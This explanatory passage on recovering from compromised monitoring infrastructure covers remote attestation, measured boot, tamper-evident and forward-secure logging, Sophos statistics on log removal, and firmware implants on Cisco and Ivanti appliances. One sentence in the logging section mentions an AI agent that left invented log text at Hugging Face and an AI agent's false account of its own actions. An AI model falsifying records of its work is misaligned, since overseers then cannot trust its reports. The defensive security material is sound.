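A backdoor can survive a repair if it isn't on the investigators' list, or a rebuild if the installer doesn't overwrite it. Advocates of measurement want a check that would catch it in either case. They argue that an organisation can decide whether to reconnect a server without knowing its full history if it has proof of what the server is running now. The proof comes from attestation, in which a separate machine compares signed evidence from the server with reference values from an untampered system.

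Defenders who rely on attestation don't need to know what the intruder did. Comparing a server's measurements with reference values would reveal every backdoor in the measured components, including kinds that nobody had seen before. A server that sends no attestation also fails the check.

This position draws on work by three standards bodies. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry association, specifies the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records and signs measurements. The latest version of its specification, *TPM 2.0 Library*, dates from March 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 800-193, a set of guidelines on firmware, the low-level software stored in hardware. The guidelines cover protection against unauthorised changes, detection of changes and secure recovery, according to NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?*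 (2018). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a general design for attestation as RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). It suggests that systems that fail attestation could lose network access or go out of service until someone repairs them.

None of these bodies calls a machine's history unimportant. NIST treats detection as one safeguard among several, and Birkholz and colleagues refer to systems verified to be in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

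### Measured boot

Attestation, as the Trusted Computing Group uses the term, covers the software that a device loaded when it started. The verifier confirms that "what's there is what's supposed to be there", in the words of the IETF's *Network Device Attestation Workflow* (2019). The device gathers the evidence through measured boot, in which each piece of software measures the next before starting it. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash.

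The process has four steps on a typical machine:

1. The processor runs its first code, often from read-only memory. That code hashes the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), sends the hash to the TPM, and then starts the bootloader.
2. The bootloader hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, sends that hash to the TPM, and starts the kernel.
3. The kernel can do the same for applications, including the monitoring agent.
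4. The TPM combines the hashes, in order, in a register that software cannot overwrite.

Nothing measures the first code that runs, so it is a root of trust. Regenscheid (2017), in a draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, writes that such a component has to be trusted because nobody can detect its misbehaviour. The TPM only records the hashes that other components send it and doesn't inspect the computer itself, so if the first code sends a false hash for the bootloader, the TPM records it.

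The register starts at zero, and software can change it only through an operation called extend:

new = H(old || measurement)

H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the TPM joins the old value and the new measurement end to end before hashing them. As Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*, the hash works in only one direction, so nobody can remove a measurement. A malicious kernel can add measurements once it is running, but by then the bootloader has recorded the kernel's hash.

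A toy rule in place of a real hash function shows the effect. Each extension of the register multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. In this example, the correct measurements are 12 for the bootloader, 45 for the kernel and 30 for the monitoring agent, and an intruder's change to the kernel turns its 45 into 46.

| Component | Correct measurement | Register | Measurement with altered kernel | Register |
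|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Kernel | 45 | 32 | 46 | 33 |
| Monitoring agent | 30 | 60 | 30 | 67 |

The final value is 67 instead of 60, although the bootloader and the agent are unchanged. The value also depends on the order of measurement, so measuring the kernel before the bootloader would give 88.

The toy rule has a weakness that real hash functions avoid. The altered kernel is in control when the agent is measured, so it could use simple arithmetic to work out that reporting 23 for the agent instead of 30 would bring the register back to 60. With SHA-256, a common hash function, finding a measurement that produces a chosen final value would take around 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

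### From the register to a verdict

To check a server, the verifier sends it a nonce, a random number used only once. The server's TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, and the signed result is called a quote. The verifier uses the manufacturer's certificates to check that the signature comes from a genuine chip, and it confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. Then it compares the register values with the reference values and passes the result to whatever controls access, such as a network switch that admits or quarantines the server.

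A final register value doesn't show which component changed, so servers also keep a log of the individual measurements. The log can sit on an ordinary disk because the verifier recalculates the register value from it. If the result differs from the signed value, the log is false or incomplete.

*Modelling Trust and Trusted Systems* (Oliver and Kuure, 2026) uses a mathematical model of the process to show that each check stops a different kind of deception. A server with altered software fails on its measurements, an impostor fails on the signature, and someone replaying an old report fails on the nonce. The model also allows for grades of trust. In the paper's example, a machine that passes every check but is new to the network ranks one level below the top, so that staff monitor it. That grade would also be sensible for a newly rebuilt server.

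Network devices can use the same process. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) describes a workflow for checking the devices' firmware and software remotely. In the Orion evictions, staff had to compare the software on network devices with the vendor's fingerprints. Devices with a TPM could send much of that evidence automatically.

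Verifying a machine by measurement depends on good reference values. Software vendors can supply them, or an owner can measure one machine and use the result for every similar machine in a data centre, as tpm2-software's *Remote Attestation Best Known Methods* (2019) suggests. Relying on one machine is risky after a compromise, because if that machine has a backdoor, machines with the same backdoor will pass and clean ones will fail. An owner should take the baseline from before the intrusion, or from a machine newly built from a source that the intruder couldn't reach.

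Reference values supplied by vendors carry a similar risk. The Orion backdoor was already in the update when SolarWinds signed it, so values calculated from that update would have matched every infected server. Owners can calculate the values themselves if the source code is public and the build is reproducible, meaning that it produces an identical program every time.

### Why the checker needs checking

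*An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols* (Petz and Alexander, 2020) uses the example of a company checking a remote server for viruses to introduce Copland, a language for describing attestation procedures. In the first procedure, the company asks the server to run its own virus checker and send back the result. An intruder who has altered the checker or its file of virus signatures can make the result come back clean.

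Adding a nonce and a signature prevents the intruder from replaying an old result, but if the checker is corrupt, the server will sign the checker's false result with a genuine key.

The company therefore needs to measure the checker as well. In the stronger procedure, an isolated part of the server, which can read the rest of the system, hashes the operating system, the checker and the signature file. The checker then runs, and the server signs both the hashes and the scan results. The company can now see that the scan found nothing and that the right program ran it with the right signatures.

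The checker has to be hashed before it runs. Otherwise, an intruder could corrupt it, wait for the false result, and restore the original file in time for the hash. The result and the hash would then both look correct. Hashing the checker immediately before it runs leaves the intruder only the short gap between the two steps, which makes the deception harder but not impossible. Because the order matters, Petz and Alexander used Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify that their software carries out the steps in the order the procedure specifies. The proof relies on some assumptions about how remote machines and parallel tasks behave.

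The checker also downloads its signatures from another server, and an intruder on that server could remove the signature for their own malware. The last version of the procedure therefore has the signature server attest to its own state too.

A monitoring agent, which depends on other machines for its rules and updates, is in the same position as the virus checker. After a compromise, a clean report from the agent is worth little unless, before the agent produced it, the organisation had measured the agent, the rules and the server that sent them.

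### When the attestation system is compromised

Every chain of measurements ends at hardware that nobody measures. In cloud computing, that hardware is often a processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that protects programs and data even from the machine's own operating system. The processor uses a key tied to the hardware to sign measurements of the software in that area.

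Attackers can steal the keys that trusted execution environments (TEEs) use to sign attestation reports. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) cites TEE.fail, an attack that Jalen Chuang and colleagues presented at a 2026 security conference. It extracted signing keys from current TEEs with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone with a stolen key can forge reports that pass verification.

The attack requires physical access to the machine, so an intruder who arrived over the network through a monitoring tool could not carry it out alone. It is a greater concern when whoever holds the machine has a reason to cheat. Imamura therefore recommends running important checks on a neutral party's machines, such as those of a cloud provider with tightly controlled data centres. The attack was on TEEs, so it is not direct evidence against separate TPM chips.

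Imamura also describes how to recover. The system in that work runs security audits and software builds inside a TEE and issues certificates of the results. If the TEE turns out to be vulnerable or compromised, recovery goes as follows:

1. The platform's operator updates its firmware and microcode (the processor's internal instructions).
2. The hardware vendor revokes the old version by publishing new endorsements, the certificates and revocation lists through which it vouches for its products.
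3. Certificates issued on the old version stop passing verification.
4. Their owners repeat each audit or build on the updated platform and obtain new certificates.

If rebuilding a program produces a different measurement from that of the running copy, the owner must also replace the running copy. A reproducible build avoids this.

Revocation begins only when the vendor learns of the problem, and until then forged reports pass. An organisation would have to recheck every machine it admitted in that period. Uncompromised machines also fail until they have the update, so a company whose servers all use the same processor could have every one fail. And new firmware may not stop a person with physical access from extracting the next key.

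The verifier is another target. Like a monitoring server, it reads data from every host, including hostile ones, and the whole organisation depends on its verdicts. It also contains a lot of code. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) counts 11 components for different hardware platforms in Trustee, an open-source verifier. A flaw in any of them could corrupt the verdicts for all platforms.

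Their alternative, TrustMee, runs the code for each platform in a sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the verifier and from the key that signs verdicts. TrustMee also hashes that code and includes the hash in the verdict, so the recipient can reject one that came from unapproved code. This applies the lesson of the virus checker to the verifier. TrustMee was about as fast as Trustee on evidence from two Intel technologies and took less than 3 milliseconds longer on AMD evidence.

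TrustMee cannot detect approved code that is wrong, and it assumes that nobody has compromised the machine it runs on. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that recipients could make the verifier attest to its own state before they accept its verdicts. That requires another verifier, which the organisation must also trust.

After the monitoring stack is compromised, the most important question is who can administer the verifier. If the stack's administrator account also works on the verifier, an intruder can replace the reference values with measurements of infected hosts, and those hosts will pass. The verifier needs its own accounts and update source, and nobody should be able to manage it through the monitoring stack.

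### Checks without a secret key

An organisation that relies on a signing key cannot tell whether a device is still infected once the key has leaked. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) presents a check that relies on timing instead of a secret key or a security chip.

The owner first restores the device to a stored snapshot. A small external computer then sends random numbers, and the device must use them in a long calculation that covers every word of its fast memory, many times over and in an unpredictable order. Malware can survive only by taking up some of that memory. The calculation still needs the data that the malware displaced, so the device has to fetch it from slower memory on every pass. If the malware displaces S bytes, the slower memory transfers B bytes per second and the calculation makes P passes, the total delay is at least

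P × S / B

An external computer can detect malware on a device if the delay the malware causes is larger than the normal variation in the device's timing. Having a faster computer elsewhere, or every password and key, does not help an intruder, because the delay depends on the speed of the device's own memory.

Doku and Dinda tested the method on a small ARM board of the kind used in embedded devices. With 500 passes over 192 kilobytes of memory, the calculation took 9.59 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 185 microseconds. Moving a single word to main memory and back on each pass added about 4,000 microseconds. Using a faster hiding place added about 1,000 microseconds, still more than five standard deviations. They ran each case 50 times and tried three statistical methods, none of which missed an attack. One method raised false alarms 9% of the time in one of its tests.

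The evidence is weaker for larger memories. A single pass over the board's full 4 gigabytes took about 28 minutes. Doku and Dinda report that an attack delayed this check by more than 200 standard deviations, but one of their two statistical tests gave a p-value of 0.097, which researchers would not usually count as significant. Too few runs might explain the mismatch between these results. A quicker option is to verify the small, fast memory first and then use the code there to hash everything else.

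The method suits a device on a workbench better than a room full of servers. The external computer and its cable must be free of tampering, the processor must run at a fixed speed, and other components must be idle or under control. The owner also needs timings from a trusted device of the same type. Ordinary PC and server processors are a particular problem because their firmware can interrupt the calculation, and owners can neither prevent nor inspect these interruptions. The method also has a root of trust, but it consists of a clock, a cable and a simple computer, which are easier to keep away from a remote intruder than a password.

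### What a matching measurement leaves open

A newly signed report can contain old measurements. A server that has been running for 200 days can sign a report today about the software it loaded 200 days ago. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that the values in a report may be much older than its signature, and that a machine may change immediately after producing the report.

Some systems continue to measure after startup. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture hashes files as programs open them, under a policy the owner sets. Imamura points out that this can reveal a replaced software library, which a measurement of the application alone would miss. But a file's hash doesn't show what happens to a program in memory as it runs. Control-flow attestation tries to fill that gap by recording the path a program takes through its own code and comparing it with the permitted paths. Sadri Sinaki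 and colleagues made TrustMee work with one such system, but its evidence had no hardware root of trust.

Organisations can narrow the gap by restarting a server immediately before attesting it. The restart clears anything that exists only in memory, and measured boot then covers whatever the server loads from disk. A NIST practice guide also describes periodic integrity checks on computers in use, which would limit how long a later change could go unnoticed.

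A match also doesn't show that the software is safe, because it identifies the program but not any backdoor or serious flaw in it. Verifiers can refuse versions with known flaws, but only after someone has discovered the flaw and updated the policy. A program that matches may also have harmful settings. Regenscheid warns that intruders may use a system's normal controls to make changes that are correctly formatted but wrong. For example, an intruder could configure a genuine monitoring agent to ignore a particular folder. The agent's program would still match its reference value, and only a measurement of its settings would reveal the change.

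The incidents described earlier show how much depends on what an organisation measures and where its reference values come from.

| What the intruder did | Would attestation have revealed it? |
|---|---|
| Put a backdoor in the Orion update | No, if the reference values came from SolarWinds' own release |
| Put fake cPGuard updates in the vendor's storage | Yes, if servers measured the updated programs and OPSSHIELD had calculated the reference values from its genuine versions |
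| Left a scheduled task on cPGuard customers' servers | Only if the servers measured their scheduled tasks |
| Added credentials to Orion victims' cloud applications | No, because the credentials were not on any host |

Measuring more of a system makes attestation more informative but harder to run. A kernel changes only when someone updates it, so its reference value is easy to maintain. Settings, scheduled tasks and customer data change constantly for legitimate reasons, and a database has no single correct value to compare with. An owner who measures everything will get many failures that a person has to investigate, much as the owner in Johansson's procedure must certify every changed file.

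Attestation is least useful against stolen accounts. An intruder with a valid administrator's password can log in to a server that has passed every check and use its genuine software to copy data or create more accounts. Even a server whose measurements are all correct therefore needs new credentials.

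## Whether records from the compromised period can be believed

Attestation can show what a server is running today, but not where an intruder went last month or which passwords they copied. Investigators need records for that, and so does anyone who wants to repair only some hosts. CISA's narrower rebuild order for Orion depended on such records.

Advocates of a full rebuild answer that the intruder could have edited those records, as Johansson warned, while advocates of repair reply that few intruders can edit every record. Each side is right about some records, so investigators have to ask who could have changed each one.

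### Who could have altered each record

Logs on the host are the least trustworthy because anyone with administrator rights there, possibly including the intruder, can change them. Reading them with the host's own software is also risky. Bellovin's (2014) lecture notes describe malicious code in the Linux kernel that supplied a Trojan horse when the machine's first process opened a certain system file, but the genuine file when any other program opened it. Tripwire, which detects changes by comparing files with stored fingerprints, would have received only the genuine file. Bellovin advises reading the disk from another machine. This avoids the compromised software but can't recover an entry that the intruder has removed from the disk.

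The compromised tool's own log store is hardly more trustworthy than the logs on the hosts. Its copies of those logs would help against an intruder who had taken over only one host. But an intruder who controls both the monitoring server and the agents could have changed both copies, so a match between them is little evidence that either is accurate.

Copies in separately administered storage are much stronger evidence. The storage counts as separate only if no account that the monitoring stack holds or manages can change or delete entries in it. A log server in another building that accepts the same administrator's password doesn't qualify. If hosts send their logs straight to the storage, it will have everything they reported before the break-in, but if the logs pass through the monitoring server first, an intruder there can remove entries on the way.

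Records kept by outsiders are the hardest to alter, because the intruder would have to break into another organisation. A cloud provider may record logins and changes to accounts, and a network provider may record which addresses exchanged traffic and how much. SolarWinds used DNS data to estimate how many of its customers the intruder had pursued. However, an intruder who has stolen a customer's administrator account may be able to switch off a provider's optional logging. Outsiders also see less. A network provider's records might show that a server sent four gigabytes to an unfamiliar address, but not which files, and would not include traffic that stayed inside the organisation.

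### Hash chains

An organisation can't make a host's log impossible to change, but it can make changes detectable. The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. With each entry, the machine stores a hash of that entry joined to the hash it stored with the previous one:

Y(i) = H(Y(i−1) || entry(i))

A TPM uses this operation to extend its register. A change to entry 5 alters Y(5) and every later value, so an investigator who recalculates the chain will find that the stored values stop matching at entry 5.

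Unlike the TPM's register, the log is an ordinary file, and the calculation needs no secret. An intruder who controls the machine can change entry 5, recalculate everything after it, and leave a chain with no mismatches. The chain protects old entries only if someone outside the machine holds a recent value of Y. The intruder can't find a different history that leads to the same value.

The outsider has to keep only one hash, usually 32 bytes long, but checking an entry against it can take a lot of data. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that proving one randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes of a hash chain.

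### Forward-secure logging

Forward-secure logging adds a secret that the machine destroys before an intruder can learn it. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined the goal in the 1990s. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a complete design. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, K(0). For each entry, the logging machine does four things:

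1. It adds the entry to a hash chain, which gives a new value, Y(i).
2. It uses the current key, K(i), to calculate an authentication tag for Y(i). Nobody can produce a valid tag without the key.
3. It calculates the next key, K(i+1) = H(K(i)).
4. It erases K(i).

An intruder who takes over the machine finds the current key and can calculate all the later ones. But the intruder can't reverse the hash to recover an earlier key, so they can't alter an entry written before the takeover and give it a valid tag. The trusted machine still has the first key, K(0), so it can calculate every key and check every tag.

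Schneier and Kelsey's scheme also encrypts each entry with a key derived from K(i), and the machine erases that key too, so an intruder can't read the old entries to learn what the defenders had already noticed.

The intruder can still delete entries or the whole file. According to Schneier and Kelsey, cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one takes something like a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through a laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. If a machine keeps logging after someone deletes entries, the remaining tags no longer fit the sequence. If it stops logging, the file lacks the entry that closes every complete log. A crash can also leave a log without that entry, so investigators have to rule out a crash.

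If the intruder gains control after the machine writes an entry but before it erases the key, they can change that one entry, which may be the record of the break-in.

The location of the starting keys matters more in a monitoring stack, because anyone who has K(0) can calculate every later key and forge the entire log. An organisation that keeps its hosts' starting keys on the monitoring server has no protection against an intruder who takes over that server. As a partial remedy, Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines regularly record one another's latest chain values. If an intruder then rewrites one machine's history, it contradicts the other machines' logs, which in some cases exposes the change even if the trusted machine is compromised.

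### Merkle-tree logs

Outsiders can check a Merkle-tree log without holding a copy of it, sharing a secret key or trusting its keeper. The keeper hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, depends on every entry. The keeper signs and publishes a new root as the log grows.

Suppose a log has four entries and an auditor wants proof that entry 3 is among them. The keeper supplies two hashes, one of entry 4 and one covering entries 1 and 2 together. The auditor hashes entry 3, joins the result to the hash of entry 4, and hashes the pair. The auditor then joins the hash for entries 1 and 2 to that result and hashes once more. If the final hash matches the published root, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the auditor has it.

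Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, because 2^20 is about a million, and at 32 bytes each the proof takes 640 bytes. For the log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a proof of 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

Auditors can also check that the keeper has only added to the log. The IETF specification for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, gives an example in which a log grows from four entries to seven. The old root is one branch of the new tree, so the keeper needs to supply only one hash, which covers entries 5 to 7. The auditor joins it to the old root, hashes the pair and compares the result with the new root. If the keeper had changed any of the first four entries, no hash could make the two match. The number of hashes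 in such a consistency proof is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up, plus one. For a million entries, that is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

All of this depends on someone asking for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach point out that if the keeper knows nobody will audit a new entry, the keeper can change it undetected. They assume that at least one auditor cannot be corrupted. A dishonest keeper can also give different people different roots, each with an internally consistent history. The IETF leaves that problem outside its specification and warns that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach propose that everyone who receives a root send it to the auditors, who compare the roots. A company could get much of the benefit by sending each root to two recipients independent of the monitoring stack, such as an outside auditor and a storage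 account at another firm.

### An intruder who arrives at entry 600,000

Suppose a host's log now has a million entries, and an intruder took full control of the host just after it wrote entry 600,000 and erased that entry's key. The last hash-chain value or Merkle root that an outside party had received by then covered the log through entry 590,000.

| Design of the log | Entries the intruder could falsify undetected | Entries the intruder could not |
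|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with no outside copy | 1 to 1,000,000 | None |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree, last outside copy at 590,000 | 590,001 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 590,000 |
| Forward-secure log, with the starting key out of the intruder's reach | 600,001 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 600,000 |

Investigators may most want the 10,000 entries from 590,001 to 600,000, because they cover the time when the intruder was still breaking in. Forward-secure logging protects these entries. Publishing roots more often would also leave fewer entries exposed. A host that writes 50 entries a second and publishes a root every minute never has more than 3,000 exposed.

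If the host keeps publishing Merkle-tree roots after the break-in, the intruder can write false entries to the log but can't revise any entry once a root covers it. An intruder who failed to hide a login when it happened can't remove the record after learning that investigators are looking for it.

Investigators rarely know exactly when an intruder arrived. Crosby and Wallach raise this as an objection to designs that protect only what the machine wrote before the break-in. If the intruder arrived at entry 600,000 but investigators put the arrival at entry 700,000, they will accept 100,000 entries that the intruder could have invented, all with valid tags. Using the earliest possible arrival date is safer. For an Orion customer, that was the day it installed the tampered update. The customer would then have to treat up to eight months of its own logs as doubtful, although most of them are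 probably accurate.

### Lies, omissions and the time after the break-in

A tamper-evident log preserves what a machine wrote, whether or not it was true. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could fill their log with garbage. A hash chain would have preserved every line of the invented log text the AI agent left at Hugging Face, and it would also preserve an AI agent's false account of its own actions in a transcript.

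Hashing also cannot recover an event that was never logged. OPSSHIELD's logs had no record of the request that first let the cPGuard attacker in, and making them tamper-evident would not have filled that gap. An auditor can prove that nobody has removed entries from such a log and still learn nothing about the break-in.

Schneier and Kelsey write that once an intruder controls a machine, no security measure can protect what it logs from then on. They add that their problem would not arise if the machine had a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one, because it could send off each entry as soon as it was written. Most company servers now have such a connection, so for them, continuously sending logs to separately administered storage is simpler than forward-secure logging and protects old entries about as well. Forward-secure logging still makes sense for devices that are often offline,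 and Merkle trees are still useful for checking the people who run the storage. But the storage also accepts whatever a compromised host sends, so investigators who want to know what that host did after the break-in need a record from another machine that interacted with it.

### How often intruders remove logs

The best figures come from intrusions investigated by the security company Sophos. Its *Cybercriminals Disabled or Wiped Out Logs in 82% of Attacks* (2023) covers 232 cases from January 2022 to June 2023. Logs were missing in nearly 42% of the cases. The 82% in the title refers only to that group, so intruders had disabled or wiped the logs in about a third of all cases.

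The share was lower in 2024. Sophos' *It takes two* (2025) reports that logs were missing in 47% of 413 cases. They were simply unavailable in 20%, intruders had cleared them in 17%, and their owners had not kept them long enough in 7%. (These appear to be shares of all cases, since they add up to almost 47%.) The 2024 figures include many customers whose systems Sophos was already monitoring, so they don't show that intruders had become half as likely to remove logs. Logs were missing in 39% of those customers' cases, compared with 66% for organisations that called for help without having the service.

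Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases up to October 2025. Logs were again often missing, mostly because they had never been available, and cases where the owner had not kept them long enough had doubled. Sophos attributes much of that increase to firewalls that by default keep logs for seven days, or in some cases 24 hours. Such a firewall's logs are independent of the monitoring stack, but they would not have helped an Orion customer who learned of the compromise months later.

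These figures give some support to the advocates of repair, because in most cases responders found no sign that the intruder had removed logs. A missing log is also only moderate evidence of tampering, since intruders were responsible for little more than a third of the missing logs in 2024.

But the figures are almost no help in judging how often intruders quietly edit logs, which is what advocates of a full rebuild fear most. Clearing a log leaves an obvious gap, and Windows records the clearing. If an intruder removes only three lines and nobody notices, the case is counted as having complete logs. The sample is also a poor guide to espionage. More than four-fifths of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees, and 40% of the 2024 cases involved ransomware, whose operators usually announce themselves eventually and so have less reason to edit logs carefully than a spy who hopes to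 stay for a year.

### Settling the question in a particular incident

Investigators first need to establish when the intruder could have gained control of the logging, using evidence the intruder couldn't change. This evidence might be a vendor's record of when the customer downloaded an update, or a cloud provider's record of the first login from an unfamiliar address. Investigators can accept log entries from before that time if a forward-secure log or an outside copy protects them. For the period after it, they need records that the monitoring stack's accounts couldn't access, and those records have to cover the whole period for every host they don't want to rebuild.

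Outside records are often incomplete, but investigators can still use them to test the host's own logs. Every connection that a network provider recorded should have a matching entry on the host. Suppose the outside records cover a random 30% of events, and the intruder has removed m events from the hosts' logs. The chance that the comparison misses all of them is

0.7^m

If the intruder removed ten events, the chance that outside records missed all of them is about 3%, so investigators will almost certainly discover that someone edited the logs. If the intruder entered one host once and removed one event, the chance that outside records missed it is 70%. Incomplete outside records can therefore usually show that an intruder edited logs somewhere, but finding no discrepancy for a particular host is weak evidence that it was untouched. The records are even less useful if the intruder knew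 which traffic the outsiders recorded and avoided it.

If investigators confirm that someone removed an entry, they should stop relying on that host's logs for the whole period, and on the logs of every other host that the same account could administer. They should rebuild all of these hosts except any they can clear using outside records alone. If a host's logs match the outside records and those records are complete, investigators can reasonably conclude that the intruder did not connect to the host in any way those records would show. They would still have to check the disk for a program that arrived with an update and has not yet made a network connection.

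## Whether reinstalling removes the intruder

When the owner of a host can't confirm from records that it is clean, they usually reinstall it. This overwrites the operating system and applications on the disk, which removes most malware. But a server also runs software that isn't on its main disk, accepts logins that other machines approve, and gets much of its old data back from a backup. An intruder who has tampered with any of these may still have access after the reinstall.

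### Firmware and management controllers

System firmware starts a server and loads the operating system. It is stored in a chip on the motherboard, so erasing the disk doesn't affect it. An intruder who has altered it may be able to put malware back every time the server starts. Many servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators switch the server on or reinstall it remotely. It has its own firmware and passwords, and keeps running while the server is off. An intruder who controls it could re-enter a reinstalled server or interfere with the installation. For a virtual machine, the layer beneath the operating system also includes the software that runs the virtual machine.

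Firmware is easy to overlook because, as NIST points out, owners may rarely or never update it during a device's life. In its SP 800-193 guidelines, NIST asks hardware makers to protect firmware, detect changes to it and restore it afterwards. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* applies these duties to system firmware and management controllers. A device might protect its firmware by checking an update's digital signature before installing it. It has to detect changes before running the firmware, for example by comparing the firmware's hash with the correct one. Recovery covers important data as well as firmware.

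The duties also cover storage devices, network controllers and graphics processors, according to *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*, by the firmware maker AMI. The paper describes three grades. A machine is Protected if all its critical devices meet the protection guidelines, Recoverable if they can all detect and repair corruption, and Resilient if they all do both. A machine that is only Protected may be unable to restore its firmware fully if an intruder gets past the protection, so buyers planning for a compromise should ask for at least the Recoverable grade.

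On an older machine, the owner may have to read the firmware chip with outside equipment, compare its contents with the vendor's copy, and rewrite the chip or replace the board. A hash reported by the firmware itself isn't enough, because compromised firmware can report a false one. Measured boot can't check the first code that runs for the same reason.

### The Cisco firewall implants

In September 2025 CISA issued an emergency order, *ED 25-03*, about Cisco's ASA firewalls. According to the order, an advanced intruder had altered the firewalls' read-only memory (ROM), which let the intruder stay through restarts and software upgrades. Cisco believed the intruder had been able to do this since at least 2024.

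Agencies had until the end of the next day to copy the memory of every public-facing ASA hardware firewall and send it to CISA. If the check found a compromise, they had to disconnect the firewall but leave it switched on, presumably because cutting the power would erase evidence. They could keep using a firewall that passed if Cisco still supported it and they installed the latest updates. CISA said that Secure Boot, a startup check on Cisco's Firepower devices, would detect the change to the ROM.

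In April 2026 CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre disclosed a second implant, Firestarter, this time on Firepower devices. It was in the base operating system under the firewall software. Cisco confirmed that it survived an upgrade to the versions released in September 2025 to fix the flaws the intruder had used. CISA (2026) warned that Firestarter could let the intruder return without exploiting those flaws again. Cisco Talos, the company's threat research team, attributed the implant to the group behind ArcaneDoor, an espionage campaign Talos reported in 2024.

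At least one federal agency had Firestarter on a firewall. The intruder installed it before 25 September 2025, and it remained on the upgraded device through the cleanup, according to SecurityWeek. CISA discovered it from outside the device, after noticing suspicious connections in its network monitoring, CyberScoop reports.

Cisco published a test that looks for a process with a particular name, but it warned that a genuine process sometimes causes a false alarm and that the name could change. A negative result therefore can't clear a device. Cisco strongly recommends reimaging, which replaces all the software on the device, including the base operating system. Firestarter survives an ordinary restart. Unplugging the device does remove it, but the sudden loss of power can corrupt the disk. CISA nevertheless required agencies to hard-reset their devices by 30 April 2026. Their checks were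 due by 24 April, which left time to copy the memory before the reset erased it.

Other makers' devices have had similar malware. The Stack reports that intruders hacked more than 20,000 Fortinet devices in 2022 and 2023, in a campaign whose malware could survive restarts and firmware upgrades. These cases show that an upgrade is a poor substitute for a reinstall. They are weaker evidence about ordinary servers, because they all involve network appliances, which are often reachable from the internet and give their owners little access to the software inside.

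### The dispute over Ivanti's factory reset

A factory reset restores an appliance's original software, often from a copy stored on the appliance. An intruder with full control may be able to alter that copy. In 2024 CISA and Ivanti disagreed about whether this was a practical danger for Ivanti's Connect Secure gateway, which employees use to reach their company's network from outside.

*Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure*, which CISA published on 29 February 2024, advised defenders to assume that a sophisticated intruder might lie dormant on a device that had been reset. In real incidents, CISA's investigators had found web shells (hidden pages through which an intruder can run commands) on devices that had passed Ivanti's Integrity Checker Tool, which compares a device's files with the ones Ivanti released. CISA's researchers also used publicly known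 flaws to break into a virtual version of the appliance in a closed laboratory network. They kept full control through factory resets and upgrades, and the checker reported nothing wrong.

Ivanti replied that neither it nor its security and government partners knew of any intruder who had stayed on a customer's device after the security updates and a factory reset. It also argued that an intruder who tried CISA's technique over the internet would lose the connection to the device and so fail to stay on it. Ivanti said that it and outside experts had assessed CISA's findings, but it didn't describe a test of its own. According to CRN's *CISA*, the company did not directly address the disagreement when a reporter asked about it.

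*Cutting Edge, Part 3* (Lin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports attempts by a suspected Chinese espionage group to make its malware survive a factory reset. The researchers, who worked for the security company Mandiant, examined an affected device after its reset and found no remaining malware. The attempt failed because the device had received at least one update since its owner first installed it, which the malware's developers had not allowed for. A device that had never been updated would not have had this protection, and the developers might correct their mistake.

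Ivanti was therefore right that nobody had documented a success. But this is limited reassurance, because customers were looking for intruders partly with a tool that had missed them. Ivanti says this tool may not detect an intruder who has returned the device to a clean state, and that customers should not rely on it alone.

CISA and Ivanti disagreed less in practice than they did in public. CISA had tested a virtual appliance, and Ivanti conceded that resets of virtual appliances had "not been consistently successful". It told customers who had not yet completed a reset to install a new build instead. A new build comes from outside the appliance, so an intruder there can't alter it in advance. For hardware appliances, there was no documented case of an intruder surviving a reset, but no published test had ruled it out. An owner who doubts the copy of the software stored on the device should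 install from external media if the device allows it. If the device's software can alter the tools that check it, CISA says the only way to establish a root of trust is to return the device to the manufacturer.

In 2025, after intruders exploited a new flaw, CISA told owners to reset their Ivanti devices even if they found no compromise. CISA (2025) then described Resurge, malware that could alter both the integrity checks and the image a device boots from. CISA still recommended a factory reset "for the highest level of confidence", but with an external clean image for cloud and virtual systems, which was close to Ivanti's advice the year before. CISA later found that Resurge can stay dormant until an intruder contacts the device, so a device that shows no suspicious activity may still be infected.

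Even an upgrade that appears to succeed may not have happened. Google Cloud describes malware for Ivanti devices that blocked upgrades while showing the administrator a realistic thirteen-step progress display. An owner should confirm the new version from outside the device.

### Barracuda's advice to replace the device

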